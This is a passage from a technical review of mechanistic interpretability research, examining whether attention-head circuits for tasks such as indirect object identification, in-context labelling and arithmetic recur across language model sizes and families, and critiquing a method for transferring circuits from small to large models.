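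Merullo and colleagues then used the small model's mechanism to make a prediction about the larger one. Their second task, Colored Objects, describes three objects and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 small does badly on it, and GPT-2 medium always names one of the three colours but is right only 49.6% of the time. The circuits for this task and for IOI contained 32 heads in total, 25 of which were in both. The S-inhibition heads were active but gave no useful signal, because they spread their attention over all the colours.

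If these heads work as they do in IOI, making them attend to the two wrong colours should make the name-movers attend less to those colours. Merullo and colleagues made the three S-inhibition heads and the negative name-mover attend this way, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing only the S-inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%. As predicted, the name-movers attended less to the wrong colours.

The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than the change in the name-movers, because the researchers needed the right answer to know which colours to suppress. The change in the name-movers shows that researchers can use a connection first described in a small model to predict the effect of an intervention in a larger one, even on a task that the small model does poorly.

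### Successor heads

Some studies follow a single type of component across model sizes instead of a whole circuit. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) looked for attention heads that turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". The paper used the weights to calculate what each head would output if it attended only to a given item. A head passed for that item if it raised the logit of the next item more than the logit of any other item in the sequence. Successor heads are those that pass for more than half of the items across eight sequences, including numbers, months and letters.

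Heads like this appeared in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Luck cannot explain this result, even though larger models have more heads that could pass by luck. A random head would pick the right day about one time in seven and the right number about one time in 200.

The evidence about how these heads work is narrower and comes mostly from one head of Pythia-1.4B. In that head, Gould and colleagues found ten features that correspond to the last digit of an item's position. For example, the same feature is active for "2", "32" and "February". When they subtracted the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head produced "eighth". Edits that raised the last digit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. Edits that lowered it usually failed, and the method did not work for days or letters. They also saw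 similar number features in other models.

That successor head also does other things, such as completing acronyms. Producing the next item in a sequence accounted for only 38% of the head's benefit to the model's predictions on ordinary text. Researchers who find a successor head in a second model can therefore predict one thing it does, but not everything that would change if they removed it.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

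*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) starts with a large model, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, whereas the studies so far start with small ones. It examines how Chinchilla converts a known answer to a multiple-choice question into the letter A, B, C or D.

Existing methods worked at this size. Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLP blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the right letter. Replacing the outputs of all 45 with their outputs on another question usually made the model give that question's answer. These are only the last components in the circuit, and Lieberum and colleagues traced the earlier ones less thoroughly.

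The most important heads attend to the correct letter and copy it. They seemed to find it by its position in the list, such as second. But this explanation held up less well with new labels than the methods did on a large model. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced A to D with random letters, the explanation recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, the model did badly and the heads appeared to contribute nothing.

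There was no smaller circuit to compare with this one. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, which is about chance, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68%. Even on artificial questions that required no knowledge, only the largest model beat chance. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because the questions were inherently difficult. Li and Subramani later studied multiple-choice circuits in models with only 2 to 4 billion parameters, which fits this explanation. Circuits could therefore now be compared across sizes, but only in a newer model family.

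One role appears in both Chinchilla and the much smaller GPT-2 medium. Chinchilla has "content gatherer" heads, which carry information from the text of the correct answer to the final token. Merullo and colleagues found heads with a similar role when GPT-2 medium did the Colored Objects task. Blocking these heads' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, about what random choice among the three colours would give. The resemblance is only qualitative, but it holds across two model families and a roughly 200-fold difference in size.

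### Learning made-up labels from examples

Gao and Gao's study of in-context learning tests recurrence on a more complicated behaviour, labelling a new sentence from examples with made-up labels. In Qwen3-4B, the mechanism has four main parts:

- **Writers** record the type of each sentence at the label that follows it.
- **Readers** attend from the end of the prompt to labels whose recorded type matches the new sentence, and copy them.
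- **A gate**, a direction in the residual stream, signals that a label has appeared more than once. Without this signal, the readers attend mainly to the first token and copy little of use.
- **Brakes** lower the logit of the most recent label, which the model would otherwise favour.

Gao and Gao repeated their interventions in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which come from different developers. They counted a result as replicated if the effect had the same direction and differed clearly from zero and from a control, even if its size was different. For example, they replaced the outputs of 20 readers with their outputs from a prompt in which the sentence types were reversed. This reproduced about 60% of the reversal's effect in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3 and 45% in Llama. Replacing the outputs of random heads had little effect.

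The circuits differ in other respects. In Qwen, two heads identify the type of the new sentence, while in the other models many heads do. The readers' signal passes partly through later layers in Qwen and SmolLM3 but goes straight to the logits in Llama. Llama's gate is also weaker. When no label had repeated, Llama still answered with a label on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen. The models share the same four-part procedure, but a detailed circuit diagram of one would be partly wrong for the others.

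Gao and Gao then looked for the same parts in four sizes of Qwen3. They measured performance by the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 2 means the model assigns the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads tested | 288 | 288 | 640 | 640 |
| Readers (removal lowers the margin) | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
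| Brakes (removal raises the margin) | 13 | 13 | 56 | 32 |
| Change in margin from adding the gate signal when no label repeats | +1.75 | +0.95 | +0.25 | +1.11 |
| Margin due to the examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Margin due to the labels' meanings | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Margin when the labels' meanings are swapped | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.35 | +1.05 |

The readers and brakes in this table are weaker evidence than those in the comparison between families, because Gao and Gao identified them only by whether removing a head lowered or raised the margin. Nearly any model that does the task will have some heads of each kind. With 95% confidence intervals, chance alone would produce about seven apparent brakes among 288 heads, so a count of 13 is not very informative. The gate result is stronger because adding a specific signal had the predicted effect in three of the four models.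 In the 4B model, the effect became clear only when they doubled the signal.

The last three rows cover labels that are meaningful words. If the examples label animals as "food" and food as "animal", the examples conflict with the words' meanings. The smallest model is evenly split between the two, while the largest follows the examples. According to Gao and Gao, all four models have the same parts, but as model size increases, the readers strengthen faster than the influence of meaning, and the brakes also suppress that influence more. Someone who studied only the 0.6B model could name the parts but would mispredict the 8B model's behavior.

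The Qwen3 models may also not be independent of one another. The five strongest readers and five strongest brakes have the same layer and head numbers in the 4B and 8B models. Gao and Gao could not tell whether this came from the models' initialisation, the order of the data or the task. But heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so neither the data nor the task could make the numbers match unless the models shared something at the start of training. If the models started from related weights, finding the same parts in both is weaker evidence of recurrence than finding them in Qwen and Llama.

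### Arithmetic and multilingual features

Researchers have often studied circuits for arithmetic. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) lists several mechanisms from earlier work, including the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 and a three-stage process for addition. Most of this research examines particular models and does not compare the same mechanism across model sizes.

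*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares how Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters handle the same arithmetic written as symbols, as code and as word problems. In all three models, the answer becomes readable from the hidden vectors at a consistent late layer, and the part of the circuit common to the three formats is necessary and sufficient for the calculation. These similarities in the overall pattern do not establish that the models calculate in the same way. The models are also related, since Meta made the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions by pruning a larger Llama model and training them to imitate larger ones.

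Comparing different families avoids that problem. *The Validation Gap* (2025) examines how Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 models detect mistakes in worked arithmetic. It describes "consistency heads", which check whether the numbers in a solution agree, so a solution that repeats the same wrong number can pass. The evidence is about recurrence between families, though, and doesn't show much about the effect of size.

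Larger models seem to share more of their internal features between languages. In 2025, Anthropic asked its model Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same features for smallness and for opposites activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

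This comparison measures how much the languages share within each model, not whether the two models have the same features. Still, it suggests that a researcher who studied only the smaller model would overestimate how much of the larger one's processing is specific to one language. Training data could also affect the amount of sharing. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) varied the mix of training languages and found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific processing when the model produces its output.

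### Whether easy tasks exaggerate recurrence

Comparing circuits across model sizes requires a task that the smallest model can do. Tigges and colleagues chose their four tasks partly for this reason, and performance on them barely improves above 160 million parameters. A transformer may have few ways to solve such tasks. IOI requires little more than noticing a repeated name and copying the other one. Induction heads and copying heads are also useful for predicting almost any text. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, would show different trends.

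The choice of tasks also hides one way recurrence can fail. If a small model cannot do a task, as with Pythia-70M on IOI or the smaller Chinchilla models on multiple choice, researchers leave it out of the comparison and never count it as lacking the large model's mechanism. Size is not the only reason for such gaps, since Gao and Gao found that OLMo-2 1B never develops readers or learns to use made-up labels, although the smaller Qwen3-0.6B does.

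In-context learning is the best evidence against the worry about easy tasks, because it is more complicated than IOI and the main parts of its circuit recur in three model families. But the tests covered only two labels, short sentences and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also show that the same parts can produce different behaviour as their relative strengths change.

The Colored Objects task suggests that circuits could also differ between models because similar heads sit at different depths. GPT-2 medium has S-inhibition heads that would help with this task, but they receive no useful signal about which colours to suppress. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question concerns arrives only after the layers that contain these heads. A deeper model might have similar heads in later layers, where they could use that information, and so solve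 the task with the same kinds of heads connected in a way that GPT-2 medium doesn't use.

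## How the number and location of important components change with model size

Even when small and large models have components that fill the same roles, the number of components in each role may differ. Researchers often expect a larger model to spread each computation over more components, which would make its circuits harder to find and understand. The circuits that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia models tended to have more components in larger models, but those models also had more components in total.

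### Count, share and concentration

Whether circuits spread out as models grow depends on what researchers measure. They can count the components needed to reach some target, such as 80% of the effect, or divide that count by the total number of components in the model to get a share. They can also measure concentration, which is how much of the effect comes from a fixed number of components, such as the top ten heads.

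Suppose a small model has 100 heads and needs 10 of them to reach the target, while a large model has 1,000 and needs 40. The large model needs four times as many heads, but they make up 4% of its total instead of 10%. Its circuit is also more concentrated if a single head accounts for most of the effect while the small model's ten heads contribute equally.

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) zeroed one attention or MLP layer at a time in four custom models with 0.4 million to 57 million parameters, and measured how well each model still represented who performs the action in a sentence. As model size increased, the number of layers that accounted for 80% of the total effect rose from 2.3 to 7.3, but their share of all layers fell from 58% to 46%.

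In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) used much smaller units, namely single neurons in MLP blocks and single channels of attention heads (a channel is one number in a head's output). He studied individual next-token predictions on ordinary text in twelve models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, including three from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Median per prediction | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
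|---|---|---|---|
| Units that supply 90% of the token's net logit | 71 (0.05%) | 132 (0.04%) | 191 (0.03%) |
| Top-ranked units whose removal changes the prediction | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| Smallest set found that gives the prediction alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Units found by tracing back to the input | 2,406 (1.7%) | 4,076 (1.4%) | 8,602 (1.4%) |

The set in the last row consists of the units that write directly to the output, the units that supply them, and so on until no new units appear. Across the twelve models, it contained 1.1% to 3.4% of the neurons and channels (not parameters), and this share did not grow with model size.

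The first row depends heavily on how contributions are counted. Units that raise the token's logit and units that lower it largely cancel out. If the positive contributions add up to 80 and the negative ones to −70, the net is 10, and Oskin stops counting once the largest units have supplied 9, leaving the other 71 points of positive contribution uncounted. He argues that most of this cancelling activity maintains the residual stream and has little to do with the prediction. Counting both positive and negative contributions without letting them cancel would raise the 7B model's figure from 191 to about 210,000, a third of its units. But the share of units still falls with model size under either method.

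The sets of two to four units are less remarkable than they look, because everything else is zeroed only at the final token. An attention channel in the set can still collect the results of normal processing at earlier tokens. The search also succeeded on only about half of the predictions in each Qwen2.5 model, and those may have been the easier ones.

The count depends on more than model size. The three models with about 1 billion parameters needed 76, 101 and 208 units to supply 90% of the net logit. Gemma 3 needed the most of the three, and more than Qwen2.5-7B.

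### Spread across attention heads

*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) provides the best evidence that important heads are less concentrated in larger models. It studies how a model's yes-or-no answer early in a conversation influences its later answers. Replacing the outputs of the ten highest-ranked heads with their outputs from a conversation with the opposite early answer reproduced the whole effect in the smallest models, 41% to 79% of it in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 28% to 40% in models with 70 to 72 billion. Ten random heads never reproduced more than 10%. But ten heads are a far smaller share of all the heads in a 70-billion-parameter model than in a small one, so the larger models might still use the same share of their heads, or a smaller one.

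A mechanism can also stay compact in the residual stream while more heads take part in it. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in several models. This removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the models' ability to copy from context, with very little lost in GPT-2 medium and large. Deleting two dimensions of the residual stream removed 82% to 96% of that ability in six models, the largest being Pythia-6.9B.

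In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) concludes that 17% to 19% of attention heads do identifiable specialised work, a share that barely changes with model size. Xu ranked heads by how much their outputs varied across prompts during training, then checked whether each high-ranking head attended mainly to a recognisable target, such as the preceding token, the first token or the current token. Heads that did so made up 19.4% of all heads in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, 18.8% in Pythia-160M and 16.9% in Pythia-410M.

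This stability comes largely from the method. Xu checked the top 30 of 144 heads in the two smaller models and the top 80 of 384 in the largest, which is 21% each time. The share of heads that passed therefore could not exceed 21%, and it came close because most of the heads checked did pass. A second method, without this limit, counted heads whose attention to the induction target was above a noise level. These made up 18.1% of heads in Pythia-160M and 18.5% in Pythia-410M, but 25.8% in Pythia-1B and 4.7% in OLMo 1B, a model from another developer.

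The number of strong induction heads did not grow steadily either. Xu found 11 in Pythia-410M and only three in each of the two 1-billion-parameter models. Ablating these heads removed nearly all the correct answers on an induction test, while ablating random heads in the same layers of the two larger models did not. However, the three models answered only 1% to 4% of the test correctly before any ablation.

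### Grouped-query attention

Models also differ in how their attention heads work. In the standard design, multi-head attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention (GQA), each head has its own queries but shares keys and values with the other heads in its group. With $h$ heads and $n$ sets of keys and values, each group has $r = h/n$ heads, and head $i$ computes

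$$\text{Attn}_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}$$

where $d$ is the size of each head's vectors and $\lfloor i/r \rfloor$ is the number of the head's group. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads and two sets of keys and values in each layer, so heads 0 to 5 share one set and heads 6 to 11 share the other. Developers use GQA because the model has fewer keys and values to store while it generates text.

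*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the design of a model's attention affects circuits more than its size does. The paper compares three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention (GQA). The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), induction on random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh ablated attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance.

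| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts this model knows | Facts all three sizes know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Cannot do the task | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh is inconsistent about how many ablations it takes to cause 80% damage to factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, giving one in the table of results and eight in part of the text. Eight is more plausible, because ablating all the attention heads in layers 0 and 4, including the most important head, reduced accuracy from about 54% to 12.7%, which is slightly less than 80% damage. The difference matters because he describes a sudden transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after which a single ablation is enough.

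The table does not show a consistent effect of size within Pythia. For induction, the number of important heads rises from 22 to 28, but their share of all heads falls from 5.7% to 2.7% because the larger model has 1,024 heads and the smaller one has 384. For IOI, the number falls. For factual recall in Pythia-6.9B, it is either 4 or 93, depending on the choice of facts.

The gap between the families is much larger. In a possibly related result, *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that all five induction heads were in the same layer of a model that uses multi-head latent attention, which computes keys and values from one compressed vector per token. The paper's hypothesis is that the shared vector causes this clustering.

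### Whether attention design explains the gap

Part of the gap comes from how many heads each ablation removes. Venkatesh zeroed values, which heads in a GQA group share, so each ablation in Qwen2.5 removed a whole group of six or seven heads. The six ablations for induction in Qwen2.5-7B therefore removed up to 42 heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. They covered 5.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's 112 groups, twice the share of heads ablated in Pythia-6.9B. A fairer comparison would also ablate Pythia's heads in groups of seven.

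The unit of ablation can't account for all of the difference on factual recall, where ablating one group in Qwen2.5-7B did as much damage as ablating 93 heads in Pythia-6.9B. But besides attention, the families differ in training data, tokenisers and training methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges, and he also used different prompt formats for the facts. In each Pythia layer, the attention heads and the MLP block receive the same input, which is why Oskin left Pythia out of his study. In Qwen2.5, the MLP block's input includes the output of the heads in its layer, so ablating heads in layer 0 disrupts the first MLP block in Qwen2.5 but not in Pythia.

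The decisive heads for IOI and factual recall in the two larger Qwen2.5 models are in layer 0. Ablating all of that layer's heads lowered factual accuracy by 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model, but damage this early could affect almost everything the model does. As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head from the middle layers. This did no harm, but it doesn't show whether layer 0 matters specifically for these tasks. He also treats the same head's dominance for easy and hard facts as a sign of a stable circuit, but a head that the model needs for most tasks would produce the same result.

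Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found heads of this kind. They zeroed random sets of heads, measured accuracy each time, and used regression to estimate each head's contribution. This can take as few as 100 evaluations, compared with 5,120 for a greedy search in Llama 3.1 8B. The heads that mattered for several tasks, which they call universal, were all in the first two layers. Zeroing head 1.29 of Llama 3.1 8B reduced accuracy by 81 percentage points on maths, 63 on coding and 38 on general benchmarks. The model then often repeated itself, and on one coding test it answered every question with a function that checks for prime numbers.

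Head 0.3, the universal head they found in Qwen2.5-7B, belongs to the same group as head 0.0, which Venkatesh identified as the most important for factual recall. His ablation would have removed both. Zeroing head 0.3 alone lowered scores by about 40 points on maths and 43 on coding, but only 5 on general benchmarks. The group is therefore probably not essential to everything the model does, but it is hard to call it a circuit for recalling facts.

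Heads shared by many tasks' circuits can also lie deeper in a model. In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani found three heads that were in the circuits for all six of their tasks. These heads are in layers 4, 9 and 15.

To find out what the layer-0 heads in Qwen2.5 do, researchers could ablate them and measure performance on unrelated tasks and ordinary text, then do the same for the other groups in layer 0. They could also ablate the heads with values from a corrupted prompt instead of zeros, to check whether the heads carry the information that decides the answer. Testing the effect of GQA itself requires pairs of models that differ only in their attention design, with several training runs of each. Venkatesh agrees that this experiment is necessary.

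### Task-specific heads in larger models

Bair and colleagues excluded the universal heads, then zeroed the five most important remaining heads for each task. The table gives the average loss of accuracy on that task in percentage points. Accuracy on general benchmarks never fell by more than 4 points.

| Task | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
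| Maths | 23 | 41 | 41 | 32 | 61 | 23 |
| Coding | 7 | 10 | 12 | 49 | 35 | 36 |
| Rhyming | 33 | 20 | 18 | 17 | 28 | 30 |
| Swearing | 73 | 36 | 80 | 22 | 61 | 33 |

They conclude that larger models concentrate abilities in fewer heads. The table only weakly supports this, since the loss in accuracy rises steadily with size in just two of the eight comparisons (coding in Llama and rhyming in Qwen2.5). Measuring the loss in percentage points also biases the comparison towards larger models, because a model that starts with low accuracy has fewer points to lose.

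Multiple-choice tests of knowledge showed the opposite trend. In the 1B and 3B Llama models, zeroing a single head reduced accuracy on two such tests to about chance, but no head in the 8B model had this effect.

All six models use GQA, so the variation between them must have other causes. The results also concern only whether heads are necessary for a task. In preliminary tests, the models performed poorly when most heads outside the task-specific set were zeroed, so the task-specific heads alone do not form complete circuits.

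### Comparing numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) studied one task in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts were questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and every model was at least 98% accurate. The corrupted prompts swapped the two numbers.

In the four Qwen models, one or two heads appeared to write the answer into the residual stream. When the residual stream was plotted along its two main directions of variation, the "yes" and "no" prompts were not separated before the heads' layer but were clearly separated after it. Adding or subtracting the main direction of a head's output shifted the model's preference between "yes" and "no". In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the prompts had already separated before the layer with the highest-scoring head, so that head was probably passing on or amplifying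 an existing signal. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Qwen models share a localised circuit, while the other two models spread the computation across many heads.

Their patching scores support only part of this. Each score is the share of the logit difference that one head restores.

| Model | Highest-scoring head | Score | Next-highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
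| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.4 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.8 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Gemma has no dominant head, but Llama's top head stands out more than Qwen2.5-7B's. The case for a difference between Llama and Qwen therefore depends on where the two groups of prompts separate. That evidence is incomplete, because the answer could already be present in a direction that the two-dimensional plots leave out. A classifier trained on the whole residual stream vector at each layer would be a better test.

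If the difference is real, it is evidence that attention design alone does not explain concentrated circuits, since Llama 3 also uses GQA. Training data or other features of the Qwen models could be responsible.

The top head's relative depth changes little with size within Qwen. The head is between 61% and 67% of the way through the layers in all four models, although its layer number ranges from 17 to 24. In Venkatesh's Pythia models, the most important IOI head moves from layer 8 to 12 to 16 as size increases, which he describes as a shift to deeper layers. But relative to the model's depth, the head is two-thirds of the way through the layers in the smallest model and halfway through in the two larger ones.

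Models of the same size can differ by more than this between training runs. Xu trained an eight-layer, 51-million-parameter model six times on retrieving a code word from earlier in the text. The method picked out four heads in the first layer in one run, and four to six heads in the last three layers in each of the other five.

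## Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller model's

The heads that matter for a task do not keep the same index as models grow, and their relative depth can change too, so a researcher can't just look up a small model's heads in a larger one. Shao and colleagues instead train a mapping between the two models' components, a method they call Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment (DFA). This requires the small model's circuit to predict the large one's, whereas finding a mechanism independently in both models shows only that it recurs.

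### How the mapping works

DFA starts with an importance score for every attention head and MLP block in the small source model. The scores come from gradient methods such as EAP-IG, applied to components instead of edges. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Multiply the row of source scores $s$ by a matrix $W$. The result, $\hat{s} = sW$, has one predicted score for each component of the target model.
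2. Convert each predicted score into a mask between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, $m_j = 1/(1+e^{-\hat{s}_j})$.
3. Run the target model on the corrupted prompt, mixing in each component's output from the clean prompt according to its mask:

$$\tilde{a}_j = m_j\, a_j^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_j)\, a_j^{\text{corrupted}}$$

4. Adjust $W$ by gradient descent to reduce

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{mixed}}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} m_j$$

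The first term of this loss is small when the mixed run gives the same predictions as the clean run. The second term penalises keeping many of the $n$ target components. Edge pruning trains masks in a similar way but adjusts each one separately, whereas DFA adjusts only $W$.

Suppose the source has components $a$ and $b$, with scores of 2 and 1 on some task, and the target has components $p$, $q$ and $r$. Let

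$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The predicted scores are 2, −3 and −2, and the masks are 0.88, 0.05 and 0.12. If $p$ outputs 5 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, its mixed output is 0.88 × 5 + 0.12 × 1 = 4.5, close to the clean value. If the model needs $r$, raising the mask on $r$ will reduce the KL divergence, so gradient descent will raise the numbers in the third column of $W$.

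On a second task, where $a$ scores 0 and $b$ scores 2, the same matrix $W$ gives 0, 2 and −6, so $q$ now ranks first. A researcher can therefore reuse $W$ on a new task by computing scores only in the source model. The predicted scores rank the target's components, and CPR, the area under the faithfulness curve, measures how good the ranking is.

### Results from Llama 3 1B to 3B

Shao and colleagues tested DFA on the six MIB tasks. In the hardest setting, they trained $W$ on five tasks and tested it on the sixth. The table gives the CPR for each task in the 3B model.

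| Method | IOI | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | Science (easy) | Science (hard) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution on the 3B model | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| DFA, trained on the other tasks | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| DFA, trained on the same task | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Scrambled source scores | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
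| Permuted columns of $W$ | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Depth rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Random $W$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last four rows are controls. Scrambling assigns the source scores to the wrong source components, and permuting the columns of $W$ sends the predictions to the wrong target components. The depth rule is untrained and links each source layer to the two target layers nearest to it in relative depth. All four controls average much lower than DFA, so the trained mapping depends on the identities of the components.

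### Whether transfer beats direct attribution

DFA averages 0.44 and direct attribution 0.38, but the whole advantage comes from IOI and the two arithmetic tasks. Direct attribution scores only 0.25 to 0.28 on these three tasks, hardly more than a random ranking, so it is easy to beat there. Even scrambled scores beat it on addition and tie with it on IOI.

Direct attribution works better on the other three tasks, where it averages 0.49 and DFA averages 0.44. Small gaps between individual scores mean little, because the multiple-choice test has only 50 questions. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found that resampling the test prompts alone could typically change a circuit's faithfulness by about 5.6 percentage points.

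The arithmetic scores of about 0.5 are still well above what direct attribution achieved, but better direct methods exist. On arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, *MIB* reports a circuit-model distance (where 0 is best) of 0.00 when EAP-IG selects edges and 0.18 when a version of it selects parts of components' outputs. Selecting outputs is less precise because each one comes with all its outgoing edges. DFA has outperformed a weak form of direct attribution on some tasks, but Shao and colleagues did not compare it with edge-level methods.

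### How much of the information comes from the source

$W$ has 369,600 entries for this pair of models, and training adjusts them by running the target model. The mapping could therefore learn a lot about the target's circuits without using information from the source model.

When $W$ is trained and tested on one task, its predictions may be accurate even if the source scores are uninformative. We can choose a $W$ that turns any single row of source scores into any predicted scores we want, as long as the source scores are not all zero. In the toy example, we could choose a matrix that turns (2, 1) into any three numbers. We can only tell whether the source scores are informative by testing $W$ on new tasks.

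Those tests are less independent than they seem. When the test task is addition, subtraction supplies 17,400 of the 30,880 training prompts, and when it is subtraction, addition supplies 72%. The two science tasks also appear in each other's training data and share their question format with the multiple-choice task. IOI is the only task without a close relative, and DFA scores 0.31 on it, compared with 0.28 for scrambled scores.

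Shao and colleagues suggest that DFA sometimes does better than direct attribution because small models give cleaner signals. Their results for the reverse direction, from the 3B model to the 1B model, don't support this. In the 1B model, direct attribution averages 0.31 and scores 0.25 on both arithmetic tasks, so its arithmetic circuits recover nothing at the sizes tested. The attribution scores could still form a pattern that $W$ can recognise as arithmetic, and $W$ could then supply target components it learned from the related task.

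$W$ might also produce nearly the same circuit for every task. If component $a$ in the toy example scored 2 on all tasks, the first row of $W$ would always add 2, −4 and 1 to the predicted scores, which favours $p$. Real models may have such components, since Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks make up much of the circuit on every task they tested. Scrambling doesn't rule this out because it moves the constant scores too.

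Shao and colleagues do not report two further controls that would help. One is to train a single set of target masks on the same five tasks without a source model. The other is to give $W$ the intact source scores from an unrelated task. If either did as well as DFA, the small model's circuit would be adding little.

Replacing the mapping's matrix with a small neural network raised the average from 0.38 to 0.50 when trained on the same task, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 when trained on other tasks. The extra flexibility seems to help the mapping fit familiar tasks at the expense of new ones. Training $W$ to reproduce the target's own attribution scores gave only 0.31 on new tasks, partly because those scores are a poor guide on IOI and arithmetic.

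### Larger gaps and other model families

The next table gives average CPR for other pairs of models, with $W$ trained on the other tasks. The Qwen2.5 averages leave out addition.

| Source and target | Direct attribution | DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 |
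| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens as the gap in size grows. Within Llama, however, DFA scores about the same from 1B to 8B as from 1B to 3B, and it scores worse from 3B to 8B, though that gap is smaller than the one from 1B to 8B. The main change is that direct attribution works much better in the 8B model.

DFA barely improves on a random mapping in Qwen2.5. One possible reason for the difference is that Meta made the 1B and 3B Llama models by pruning a larger one, so their components may correspond more closely than those of separately trained models.

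The controls are also less reassuring for these pairs. From Qwen2.5-0.5B to 3B on multiple choice, two of the three attribution methods gave 0.57 and 0.60 with scrambled scores, but at most 0.37 and 0.36 with real ones. From Llama 3 1B to 8B on IOI, one method gave 0.56 with scrambled scores and at most 0.43 with real ones. These results contradict the paper's claim that DFA beats simple baselines in all cases.

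The paper often summarises its results by dividing DFA's CPR by that of direct attribution. This ratio overstates DFA's performance, because even a useless ranking has a CPR of 0.25. On multiple choice from Qwen2.5-0.5B to 1.5B, the ratio is 28%, but DFA gets only 6% of the way from 0.25 to the direct score. On IOI from 0.5B to 3B, one method has a ratio of 100% because both scores are 0.25.

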